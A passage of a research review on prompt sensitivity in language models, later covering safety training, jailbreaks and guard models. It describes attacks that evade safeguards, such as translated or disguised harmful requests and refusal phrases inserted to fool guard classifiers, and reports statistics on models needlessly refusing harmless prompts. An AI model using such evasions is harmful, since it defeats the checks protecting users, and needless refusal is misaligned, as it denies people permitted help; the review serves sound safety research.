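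Figures in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) show how much vector length can affect the distance between hidden states. The paper compared the final hidden states of prompts that differed only in formatting, such as capitals and punctuation. Mistral 7B's states pointed in more similar directions than Llama 2 7B's, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 against 0.77 (1 means the same direction), but they were almost three times as far apart, at 208 against 75.

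Vector length is less of a problem for the product of the two factors. If every vector at a layer doubled in length and the later layers compensated, the distance would double, the gradient would halve and the limit would stay the same. In some layers of the GPT-2 and Pythia models, the distance dropped suddenly while the gradient jumped, which looks like this kind of rescaling.

The claim about grouping also lacks a comparison. A distance of 70 between prompts with the same meaning would be small if prompts with different meanings were 200 apart. Liu and Chu measured only pairs with the same meaning, and they cite earlier work that found language models do group prompts by task.

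### Typos, synonyms and templates

Comparing different edits at the same layer of the same model avoids the problem of length. Liu and Chu made one to three small edits to each prompt. In most cases, typos moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals or punctuation, and then by synonyms. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenisation, although a typo also removes information. *Brittlebench* likewise found that surface changes hurt accuracy more than paraphrases do. But replacing up to three words is a mild paraphrase, so a thorough rewrite could have a larger effect.

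Liu and Chu also found that the template accounted for more of the variation in the logits than the question did in nine of the 11 models. Logits can change without changing the answer, so this doesn't show that templates mostly determine the answers. Suppose one template gives options A and B logits of 5 and 4, and another gives them 1 and 0. Both logits differ by 4 between the templates, but A still leads by 1. Several of the templates also neither end in "Answer:" nor ask for a letter, so the letters' logits may be a poor guide to the model's answer, as with the rigid scoring that Hua and colleagues criticised.

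Liu and Chu compared the limit with an existing measure of behaviour, PromptSensiScore. This is the share of template pairs in which the model answers a question correctly with one template and wrongly with the other. Within each of the four model families, models with a higher average limit had a higher score. However, each family contained only two or three models, and if there were no relation, all four trends would point upwards by chance one time in 16.

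### Forcing the distance to zero

The steering experiment was meant to test cause. Liu and Chu ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from a second prompt of the same meaning, and let the remaining layers finish. They then compared the resulting log-probability with the one that the second prompt normally produces. These are the averages for Qwen1.5 4B on ARC-Challenge:

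| Point of replacement | Difference in log π | Equivalent factor in probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The other models and tests showed the same pattern, but part of it follows from the experiment's design. The experiment copies the second prompt's state into the first and then measures how closely the first prompt's output matches the second's. Copying the state after the last layer would give a perfect match, because that state alone determines the output. When the state is copied at earlier layers, the remaining differences presumably come from the states of the other tokens, which can still affect the output through attention.

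The experiment therefore confirms that wording affects the output through the hidden states, as it must in any such network, but it does not show that the distance itself is responsible. A useful control would move the state equally far in another direction. Steering also makes two answers agree whether or not they are right, since copying the state of a prompt that leads to a wrong answer reproduces the error.

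None of the 11 models had more than 4 billion parameters, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. It is unknown whether the measurements hold for current commercial models.

### Attention heads that name the task

A distance combines all the differences between two prompts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked instead for components that represent the task. They used 13 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, the opposite of a word or the maker of a product.

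Each task had two styles of prompt. An instruction prompt might read "The capital city of Japan is", and an example prompt might read "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". Accuracy varied widely between the styles and within them. When naming opposites, Llama 3.1 8B was about four times as accurate with the best prompt as with the worst.

To see what an attention head contributes, the researchers put its output directly through the step that normally turns the last hidden state into logits. They then looked at the ten tokens with the highest scores. Some heads produced the answer itself, such as "Tokyo". Others produced words that describe the task:

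| Prompt | Head | Some of its top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The capital city of Japan is | Layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
| England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan: | Layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
| The company that produces Mini E is | Layer 16, head 25 | companies, firms |
| The antonym of push is | Layer 13, head 22 | opposite, reverse |
| dog: dogs; shoe: shoes; mouse: | Layer 13, head 22 | multiple |

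Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. A head counts as one for a given task and style if, on at least 10% of the prompts, one of its top ten tokens is on a list of words for the task. The rule is lenient and choosing the words takes judgement, but lists written by three commercial language models led to similar sets of heads.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the two styles shared 73% of these heads on average, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly. To check whether the heads do the same job in both styles, the researchers recorded their average output on prompts of one style and inserted it into prompts that mention no task, such as "Japan:". The model then sometimes gave the right answer. Outputs recorded from instructions worked about as well as outputs recorded from examples, but outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not have the same effect.

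Depending on the task, the inserted outputs restored between 10% and 90% of performance, so other components must also represent the task. Earlier research found some of these, called function vector heads, and reported that instructions and examples mostly rely on different ones. Few lexical task heads are also function vector heads. Prompts of different styles therefore rely on some, but not all, of the same components.

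Base models also have the heads, in largely the same places and with comparable effects, but they have fewer of them for most tasks. Pretraining on next-token prediction is apparently enough to create them, and instruction tuning adds more.

### Weak signals and competing tasks

Prompts that led to right answers tended to activate more of these heads, and more strongly, than prompts that led to wrong ones. Adding solved examples had a similar effect. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the strength of their output.

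Yang and colleagues then tried to repair failed prompts by replacing the heads' output with a scaled-up average from successful prompts. This corrected some answers, and as the scale increased, more of the answer-producing heads output the right word.

This is better evidence about cause than copying a whole hidden state, because it changes only selected heads and uses an average, which contains little about any one answer. It shows that a stronger task signal can lead to a right answer. In a programming test, moderately boosting the "Python" heads made the model write Python instead of JavaScript 90% of the time, while a larger boost made it repeat the word "Python". These results do not fully establish that a weak signal caused the original error, since strengthening the signal might also make up for a fault elsewhere. A more direct test would be to weaken the heads' activity on a successful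 prompt to the level found on failed ones and check whether the answer becomes wrong.

Other errors occurred when a prompt activated the heads for a different task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America", but the intended answer was the manufacturer, Dodge. The Hwasong-6 example is ambiguous because North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country of origin. Prompts with this example activated the heads for companies less and the heads for countries more than prompts with only clear examples did.

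A second test used lists of numbers. With the examples [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, the model picked the even number from new lists 94% of the time. With [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4, its accuracy was 0%, because these examples also fit the rule "pick the first number".

Whether these are errors is debatable. Nothing in the second pair of examples favours choosing the even number over choosing the first one, so the model was wrong only about what the researchers had in mind. The two versions provide different evidence about the task, so this is ambiguity rather than prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. It fits the theory of Xie and colleagues that a model infers a hidden concept from its prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest that lexical task heads may be one way a network accumulates such evidence.

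### How the words of a question combine

Qin and colleagues measured how groups of words jointly affect the answer. Their example is "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner, although neither word suggests one by itself. They hide words by replacing them with a neutral token and record a score v each time, which is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the right answer. The interaction between two words is

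I(green, hand) = v(both visible) − v(only green) − v(only hand) + v(neither)

If the four scores were 2.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the interaction would be 1.7. Larger groups use the same alternating signs, and an interaction among k words combines 2ᵏ scores. Qin and colleagues also use a second kind of interaction, which takes effect when at least one word in the group is visible.

Together, the interactions reproduce the model's score for every combination of visible and hidden words. The same arithmetic works for any function, even a table of random numbers, so this does not show that the network reaches its answer by combining words in this way. The largest 3–5% of the interactions alone reproduce the scores with little error, which is more informative, although the method is designed to find a breakdown with few large effects.

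The researchers then kept the question and the answer options the same and changed only the template, for instance from "Answer:" to "ANSWER::". If an interaction has strength a with one template and b with the other, its instability is

|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2)

For a question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing the template moved the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" from 0.624 to 0.608, an instability of 0.03. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.518 to −0.059, an instability of 2, the maximum, and the model's answer changed from right to wrong. The overall metric, Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity, averages the instability of the stronger interactions over all questions and all pairs of five templates.

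Among 50 open models, the metric ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5 72B Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral 7B. Even 1.27 is high, since an interaction that kept its sign would have to grow about 4.5-fold to produce that value. Most of the stronger interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same.

Qin and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability that tests of the output miss. Some of it may be harmless, because any interaction that changes sign scores 2, even if it was barely strong enough to count, and changes in different interactions can cancel out. But models with lower scores gave the same answer more often across templates, so the metric is at least related to behaviour.

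### Four factors that lower the metric

Instruction-tuned models scored lower than their base versions in almost every pair. The base version of Llama 2 70B scored 1.51, and the chat version scored 1.43. Larger models also scored lower. In the Qwen2.5 Instruct series, the score fell steadily from 1.68 at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.27 at 72 billion.

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, generally scored higher than dense models, which use them all. A Qwen3 model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token scored 1.58, compared with 1.48 for a dense Qwen3 model with 4 billion. But the base version of Mixtral, which uses 13 billion per token, scored slightly lower than the dense Mistral 7B.

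Solved examples were the fourth factor, and in most models the first example made the largest difference. But the prompts with examples also included an extra instruction to choose the best option and reply only with its letter, which could explain some of the improvement. The comparison between base and tuned versions is cleaner because both usually share the same pretraining, but it cannot separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of any later training.

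All four factors mainly stabilised interactions among few words, which were already the most stable. Interactions among many words stayed unstable, and Qin and colleagues infer that complex combinations are hard for models to stabilise. Part of the difference may be arithmetic. If the scores vary independently with standard deviation σ, an interaction among k words has standard deviation 2^(k/2) × σ, which is 2σ for two words and 16σ for eight. Sentences with hidden words are also unlike ordinary text, so their scores may be erratic.

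Qin and colleagues propose that unstable interactions are the underlying cause of prompt sensitivity. But an interaction is a sum of output scores, so it describes in detail how the output responds to a question and is not a separate mechanism that produces that response. They did not test whether interactions are a cause by altering anything inside a network. Their comparisons can help identify which kinds of model and prompt are more stable, but finding out why requires other methods.

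### Drifting apart while sharing components

Liu and Chu found that the hidden states of prompts with the same meaning move apart inside the network, and Yang and colleagues found that the model uses many of the same attention heads for such prompts. These findings are compatible because the distance depends on every number in the hidden state, while a head may affect only some directions. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, one for the task and one for the style of the prompt. The states (5, 0) and (5, 70) are 70 apart but represent the task equally strongly. If the second state were (2, 70), it would represent the task more weakly and the model might give a different answer, but the distance would still be about 70.

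However, the shared heads are evidence against Liu and Chu's stronger claim that models have to learn each wording separately. If the heads' output from an instruction can replace their output from a set of examples, the model has learned something about the task that does not depend on the wording. It is unclear how far this extends, since the tasks were simple enough to describe in a word or two.

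Qin and colleagues' figures also allow a rough test of whether the distance between hidden states explains sensitivity. Tuned models are more stable by the interaction metric, so if distance explained sensitivity, their hidden states should be closer together. In 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned one had the smaller distance in nine and the more similar directions in seven, about what chance would predict. The test covers only the final layer and assumes that the interaction metric measures sensitivity well.

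A better measure would count only the part of the difference that affects the answer. Liu and Chu's first formula does this for small differences, because it multiplies the difference by the gradient before the difference's direction is discarded. Even a small difference along the gradient can determine which of two nearly tied answers the model gives.

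## Experiments that change or trace the training data

Researchers can test what causes a model's reactions to wording by training a model on data they have altered in a known way. If everything else stays the same and the reactions change by more than chance would explain, the alteration must have caused the change. Measuring a finished model cannot separate the suspected causes, because they are all present at once.

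Such an experiment shows that a pattern in the data can cause a weakness, but not that it did so in commercial models, whose training data are secret. A few developers publish their data, so researchers can count how often something occurs in it and compare the counts with the model's errors. This comparison shows only a correlation, but it uses text that the model learned from.

### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

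*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can learn to rely on the grammar of a question instead of its meaning. It describes grammar by syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur in training text. The template of "Where is Paris located?" is an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and a past participle. If most training sentences with this template concern geography, a model could answer "France" from the template and the name alone. A trained model still answered "France" when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but makes no sense.

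To find out whether training data can create this habit, the researchers built 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each subject area had its own sentence pattern, worded vaguely so that no word such as "located" revealed the area. For instance, a sentence linking a place to its country stated only that the two have "a fundamental association". The researchers then trained three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 further on these examples and tested them on several wordings. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned versions when a fact appeared in its own area's pattern and in another area's.

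| Wording of the prompt | 1B, own pattern | 1B, other pattern | 7B, own pattern | 7B, other pattern | 13B, own pattern | 13B, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 42% | 92% | 51% | 94% | 40% |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 91% | 40% | 91% | 43% | 93% | 42% |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 90% | 41% | 90% | 49% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24% | 25% | 22% | 27% | 13% | 24% |
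| Paraphrase with a new structure | 53% | 44% | 75% | 63% | 84% | 50% |

With the wording used in training, accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when a fact appeared in a sentence pattern from another subject area. That pattern was common in the training data, so only its combination with the subject was new. Using a larger model did not help. The drop occurred even though the words were spelled correctly and the meaning was unchanged, so it is prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. A link between subject and sentence pattern in the training data was enough to cause it.

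Substituting antonyms hardly lowered accuracy within a subject area, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign that grammar can override meaning. But the sentences are so vague that the right response to a reversed one is unclear. The row with random words shows that the Paris example is unusual. Nonsense in the familiar pattern led to the trained answer in at most 24% of cases, so the models needed a reasonably fluent sentence as well as the pattern.

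Real training text never ties a subject so rigidly to one sentence pattern. Shaib and colleagues recommend more varied patterns within each subject, but the table compares prompts rather than training sets, so it does not measure how much the variety would help.

They also looked for the habit in released models, using tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instruction examples used in OLMo 2 7B's training. When the models judged the sentiment of short messages, OLMo 2 7B's accuracy on prompts with synonyms was 85% for familiar patterns and 48% for unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and GPT-4o mini scored 100% and 44%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

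These gaps are weaker evidence than they look. Shaib and colleagues could not know which patterns each model had seen with which examples, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and as unfamiliar if it answered wrongly. A model that fails a question in one wording will often fail it again when synonyms replace a few words, so this rule creates part of the gap by itself. Some figures also appear to rest on very few prompts, since all four of Llama's accuracies with familiar patterns are multiples of one sixth. The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. They also did not test reasoning models. OLMo 2 7B's refusal rate for harmful requests also changed with the sentence pattern, sometimes rising and sometimes falling.

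### Facts that a model knows but does not use

How often a name occurs in training text also seems to matter. McCoy and colleagues had to estimate such frequencies from public web text, but *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) counted names in Dolma, the published pretraining data of the OLMo models. Many facts can be stated in two directions. For example, one can say that a famous country contains an obscure village, or that the village lies in the country. The OLMo models recognised a fact readily when its subject was common in the data and its object rare, but struggled with the inverse. The difference in frequency correlated strongly with performance. Llama and Qwen models showed the same asymmetry, although their data are secret. Nobody retrained a model with the frequencies changed, so the counts support a causal explanation but do not prove it.

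An experiment by Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, shows what the influence of training data may look like in use, although it neither changed nor traced any training data. They asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" Each pair appeared in six phrasings and in both orders. In separate prompts, they asked the models for the lengths, populations or heights. Comparing the numbers the models gave would have produced more right answers than their direct choices did, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain many of the errors.

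Lehmann and colleagues suspected that models took shortcuts based on three cues: the order of the two names, the popularity of each, and the association of a name with words such as "longest". Popularity often points to the right answer, since people tend to look up the tallest mountains. They therefore selected comparisons in which each cue favoured the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. For each cue, they divided a model's accuracy when the cue favoured the right answer by its accuracy when the cue favoured the wrong one. A model that is right 80% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second has a ratio of 2.

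Order had the strongest effect, with a ratio of almost 2 for the smallest Qwen3 model. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. For the smallest models, a simple formula based on the three cues predicted the choice better than the model's own numbers did. Larger models followed their numbers more often, especially when the numbers were accurate or far apart. Letting the Qwen3 models reason first raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 points, though they sometimes seemed to settle on an answer and then produce numbers to fit it.

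Swapping two names does not change the question's meaning, so the effect of their order is also prompt sensitivity. Differences in how often names occur in web text cannot explain this effect, because each name appeared in both positions. Those differences are a more plausible cause of the popularity effect, but the study measured popularity by page views, which only approximate frequency in training text.

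### Safety examples that cover too little

If training data influence which wordings a model answers well, they may also influence which harmful requests it recognises. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt argued that safety training covers far less variety than pretraining, so a model can understand a harmful request that resembles none of its safety examples and help with it as it would with any other. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues proposed that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of the answer. Both explanations came from work on models that are now old, but researchers have since tested these explanations on newer models.

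Language offers a test of the first explanation, because most safety examples are in English. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, put 200 harmful requests to open models in English and in translation, covering 60 languages in all. The figures give the share of requests with which each model complied:

| Model | English | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% |
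| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Olmo behaves as the explanation predicts, but Llama does the opposite. A model may also do less harm in a language because it is less capable in that language, which would hide gaps in its safety training. The two steadiest models show that safety can carry over to other languages, although GPT-OSS also refused 32% of the matched harmless requests. That figure probably overstates the problem, since human reviewers agreed in only 65% of cases that such requests were harmless.

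Experiments that vary the training languages give better evidence about cause, but their results disagree. *CultureGuard* (2025) trained guard models (filters that label text as safe or harmful) on between 2 and 12 languages and tested them on 20. The models did about as well on languages missing from their training as on those included. Going from two training languages to four helped considerably, and adding more helped less and less. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests and found that safety examples in widely used languages did not reliably improve safety in other languages unless the training also included some examples in those other languages. The two tasks differ in that a guard model only has to recognise harm, while a chatbot must also respond appropriately. When Neuwinger and colleagues added their own multilingual examples to safety training,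 models complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones.

More varied training data does not always help, though. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trained guard models on additional kinds of misbehaviour and tested them on kinds they had not seen. They became consistently better at detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, but did no better or even worse on some other kinds. Narrow data can therefore explain some missed harm, but adding different examples doesn't reliably fix the rest.

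### Safety training that fades after the opening

Next-token training offers a reason why safety training might affect mainly the start of an answer. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, derive it from the penalty −log p. When the correct next token has probability p, the penalty pushes its logit upward with a strength of

1 − p

Suppose a model without safety training gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05. Safety training pushes that probability up, and the size of the push is one minus the probability, or 0.95. Once the refusal has begun, the model can already predict how it continues and may give the next word a probability of 0.99, which leaves a push of only 0.01. Training therefore changes how the answer starts but barely changes the model's behaviour later in the answer. If the answer doesn't start with a refusal,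 little of the safety training applies.

Lyu and colleagues prove this for instruction tuning and for a common form of preference alignment, assuming that the untrained model is nearly certain of the later tokens. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few tokens, but only to around 0.5, where the push from training is still half its maximum. The researchers accept that their measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption. The theory therefore explains why training affects the opening tokens most, but not why it would have no effect on later ones.

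They also retrained Llama 2 7B Chat on three kinds of examples and measured how often it continued a reply that had already begun to turn harmful. The ranges cover harmful passages of different lengths.

| Examples used in retraining | Reply turned harmful at the start | Reply turned harmful later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Refusals that recover from a harmful start | 4–21% | 18–34% |
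| Refusals that recover at any point | 7–21% | 3–6% |

The model was trained to predict the next token in all three cases, so the weakness depends heavily on the training examples and is not an unavoidable result of that objective. If every example refuses from the first word, the training data contains no answer that starts to comply and then stops. Even the best examples left failure rates of up to 21%, so the remedy is partial, and a small model from 2023 may not be representative.

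*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trained a model to assess the request before deciding how to answer. The researchers compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without safety training throughout the reply. The differences were spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the rest of the reply became safer or less safe to match the new one. So a few tokens still largely determine how safe the reply is, but they now come after the model has examined the request.

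A model may also register harm even when the effect on its output is shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful answer gets longer. The signal is easiest to detect at the marker tokens that normally open the assistant's turn.

### Guard models that look for refusals

In guard models, the link between a pattern in the training data and a shortcut is unusually clear. Some guards judge a chatbot's reply as well as the user's request. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets used to train them. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 replies to harmful requests are refusals, and every refusal is labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". A guard can therefore score well in training by treating any refusal phrase as proof that a reply is safe, even though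 a reply can contain both a refusal phrase and harmful content.

The researchers added refusal phrases to harmful replies and left the harmful content unchanged. For comparison, they added neutral sentences. The table gives the share of 282 harmful replies for which at least one of three added sentences changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful:

| Guard model | Training data | Refusal phrase | Neutral sentence |
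|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 more varied safe replies, some of which explain a danger or offer other help instead of refusing. Guards trained on this dataset were hardly more sensitive to refusal phrases than to neutral sentences. This would be expected if the data caused the shortcut, but the guards also differ in other ways, and Feng and colleagues did not retrain one guard on both kinds of data. Guards with undisclosed training data also had the weakness, and it was generally stronger in smaller versions of a guard than in larger ones.

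In seven guards, the researchers then switched off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the internal components, chosen for their link to the shortcut. On average, refusal phrases at the start of a reply now changed the verdict in 3.4% of cases, down from 16.4%, though the rate for GuardReasoner 1B was still 11.7%. The five guards that also classify whether a reply is a refusal could still do so about as well as before, so the shortcut is partly separate from the ability to recognise refusals.

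### Training models to state the intent

If ordinary safety examples teach a model to react to surface features, examples that spell out the user's purpose might teach it to look past them. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) trained three models to write down what the user wants before answering. For the two open models, the training set combined 100 disguised harmful requests with 500 ordinary ones. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the descriptions of intent and the answers.

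Before this training, all three models refused each of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. The table shows how often they gave fully harmful answers in a test that reworded the same requests to hide their purpose:

| Model | No extra training | More ordinary safety examples | Prompt that asks for the intent | Training to state the intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 98% | 32% | 19% |
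| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% | 100% | 89% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 96% | 60% | 40% |

Adding more safety examples of the usual kind had no effect here, so a simple shortage of examples does not explain the failure. But the intent training both makes the model state the purpose of a request and includes disguised requests, which the ordinary examples lacked. A fair comparison would need a model trained to refuse the same disguised requests without stating their purpose.

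When the researchers trained Llama to state intent using only ordinary requests, it still gave harmful answers at a high rate. The rate fell as they added disguised harmful requests, so learning to describe intent is not enough without examples of hidden harm. The researchers also gave the trained models' descriptions to the original models. The original GPT-4.1 mini then refused nearly all the disguised requests, and Llama refused many more than before, while Qwen improved less. GPT-4.1 mini and Llama usually acted on the purpose of a request once the text stated it, so much of their failure lay in working out that purpose or using it when answering.

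The training also made Llama and GPT-4.1 mini less likely to refuse harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "smash" an exam. Training on ordinary safety examples made such refusals more common. The method was still far from secure, since Qwen failed on 49% of requests in another test. Llama also lost 4.8 points of accuracy on a set of school science questions.

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, applied the idea to guard models that judge requests. Annotators described the intent behind 1,275 difficult prompts and labelled each prompt as safe or harmful. Even people found this hard. Their chance-corrected agreement on the labels was 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and their labels matched the source dataset's for only 72% of the prompts.

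The most useful comparison is between two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, both trained by reinforcement learning to reason, state the intent and then give a label. One version was rewarded for the correct label and format. The other was also rewarded for describing the intent as the annotators had, at a similar length. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are justified. Over five benchmarks, it averaged 0.749 for the original model, 0.818 with the label reward and 0.836 with the added intent reward. The confidence intervals for the last two, 0.807–0.830 and 0.824–0.847, overlap slightly.

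Rewarding an accurate description of the intent therefore accounts for only a small part of the total improvement. The benefit of training on the guard's own mistaken descriptions was even less certain. The best run raised the score of a simpler trained guard from 0.792 to 0.812, but the average over ten runs was 0.795.

On two test sets, about two thirds of that simpler guard's errors were harmful prompts that it had labelled safe, often because its description of the intent repeated the user's cover story. On a set of real conversations, it flagged many harmless prompts that contained alarming words. In a few of these cases, its description of the intent was nearly identical to the better guard's, but its label was the opposite. A guard can thus describe a harmless purpose correctly and still flag the prompt because of a keyword. About 30% of the simpler guard's errors were not corrected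 by any of three forms of intent training. Many of these involved disguised requests, dual-use requests, or harmless prompts with alarming words.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

Better training cannot help a model detect a purpose that leaves no trace in the text, so OpenAI changed what its safety training teaches. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the new method, which the company used for GPT-5. Earlier training taught a model to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. The paper illustrates the result with two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same potentially dangerous technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model answered one in full but refused the other because its wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

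Safe-completion training rewards the model for the content of its answer instead. One grader scores how safe the answer is, s, and another how helpful it is, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose a complete set of dangerous instructions scores h = 1 for helpfulness and s = 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets a reward of 0.1, and a general explanation that omits the dangerous details, with h = 0.6 and s = 1, gets 0.6. The model thus learns to give as much help as the safety policy allows. For a dual-use request, it can give everyone the same limited answer without having to guess who is asking.

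OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, one using refusal training and the other safe-completion training. The researchers tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers to dual-use requests and was about as safe as the refusal-trained version on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. In a separate comparison on prompts about illegal activity, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained version's in 30%.

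Because the two models shared the same pretraining and general design, the difference must come from the safety training. Part of the trouble with dual-use requests therefore came from what developers had rewarded, not from tokens or internet text. The result does not show that the new model detects intent any better, because it may only depend less on detecting it.

The failures that remained tended to be less severe. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though the two models differ in much more than their safety training. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion version did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, and reviewers still rated about one in ten of its answers unsafe or borderline unsafe. OpenAI's policy still requires the model to refuse when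 a user clearly states a harmful purpose, even if the information would otherwise be allowed, so the model must still recognise stated intent. When the purpose is unclear, it must judge which details would make an answer dangerous, and it still misjudges some dual-use requests.

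## Tests that keep the task and change the intent

Many safety tests give a model a set of harmful requests and a separate set of harmless ones, then count the refusals. These tests cannot show whether the model responds to the user's purpose, because the sets can differ in other ways. If the harmful requests concern explosives and the harmless ones concern cooking, the model can separate them by topic. It could also use technical vocabulary, length or difficulty. To isolate intent, researchers write several versions of one request that ask for the same thing for different reasons. If the model's responses differ more between versions than between repeated runs of the same version, it must be reacting to the words that express the purpose.

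A model that refuses a malicious request might still be reacting to single words. If it refuses every request containing "steal", it will refuse a thief, but also someone who asks how to steal second base in baseball. Researchers therefore also need to test models on harmless requests that contain alarming words.

### Alarming words in harmless requests

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions with vocabulary similar to that of harmful ones. They wrote 25 questions for each of ten types, including figures of speech, video games, definitions and historical events. They also made 200 harmful counterparts by changing as few words as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program) became "kill a person".

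With its original system prompt, Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the harmless questions, and refused all but one of the harmful ones. A small Mistral model refused almost none of the harmless questions but complied with even the most dangerous requests. Röttger and colleagues attribute the needless refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive reaction to certain words. Llama 2 refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context such as a game, although it mostly recognised the context.

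XSTest pairs prompts that have similar wording but ask for different tasks, such as stopping a program and killing a person. A model can therefore tell them apart without inferring why the user is asking.

Current models have almost stopped making this mistake on XSTest. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put its harmless questions to six models in August 2026, along with two newer collections of prompts that look more dangerous than they are. These are the shares that each model refused:

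| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |

Models therefore still refuse prompts needlessly, but XSTest has become too easy to detect this. Some of the blocking also comes from a separate filter, which stopped 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Opus 5, almost three times as many as the model itself refused.

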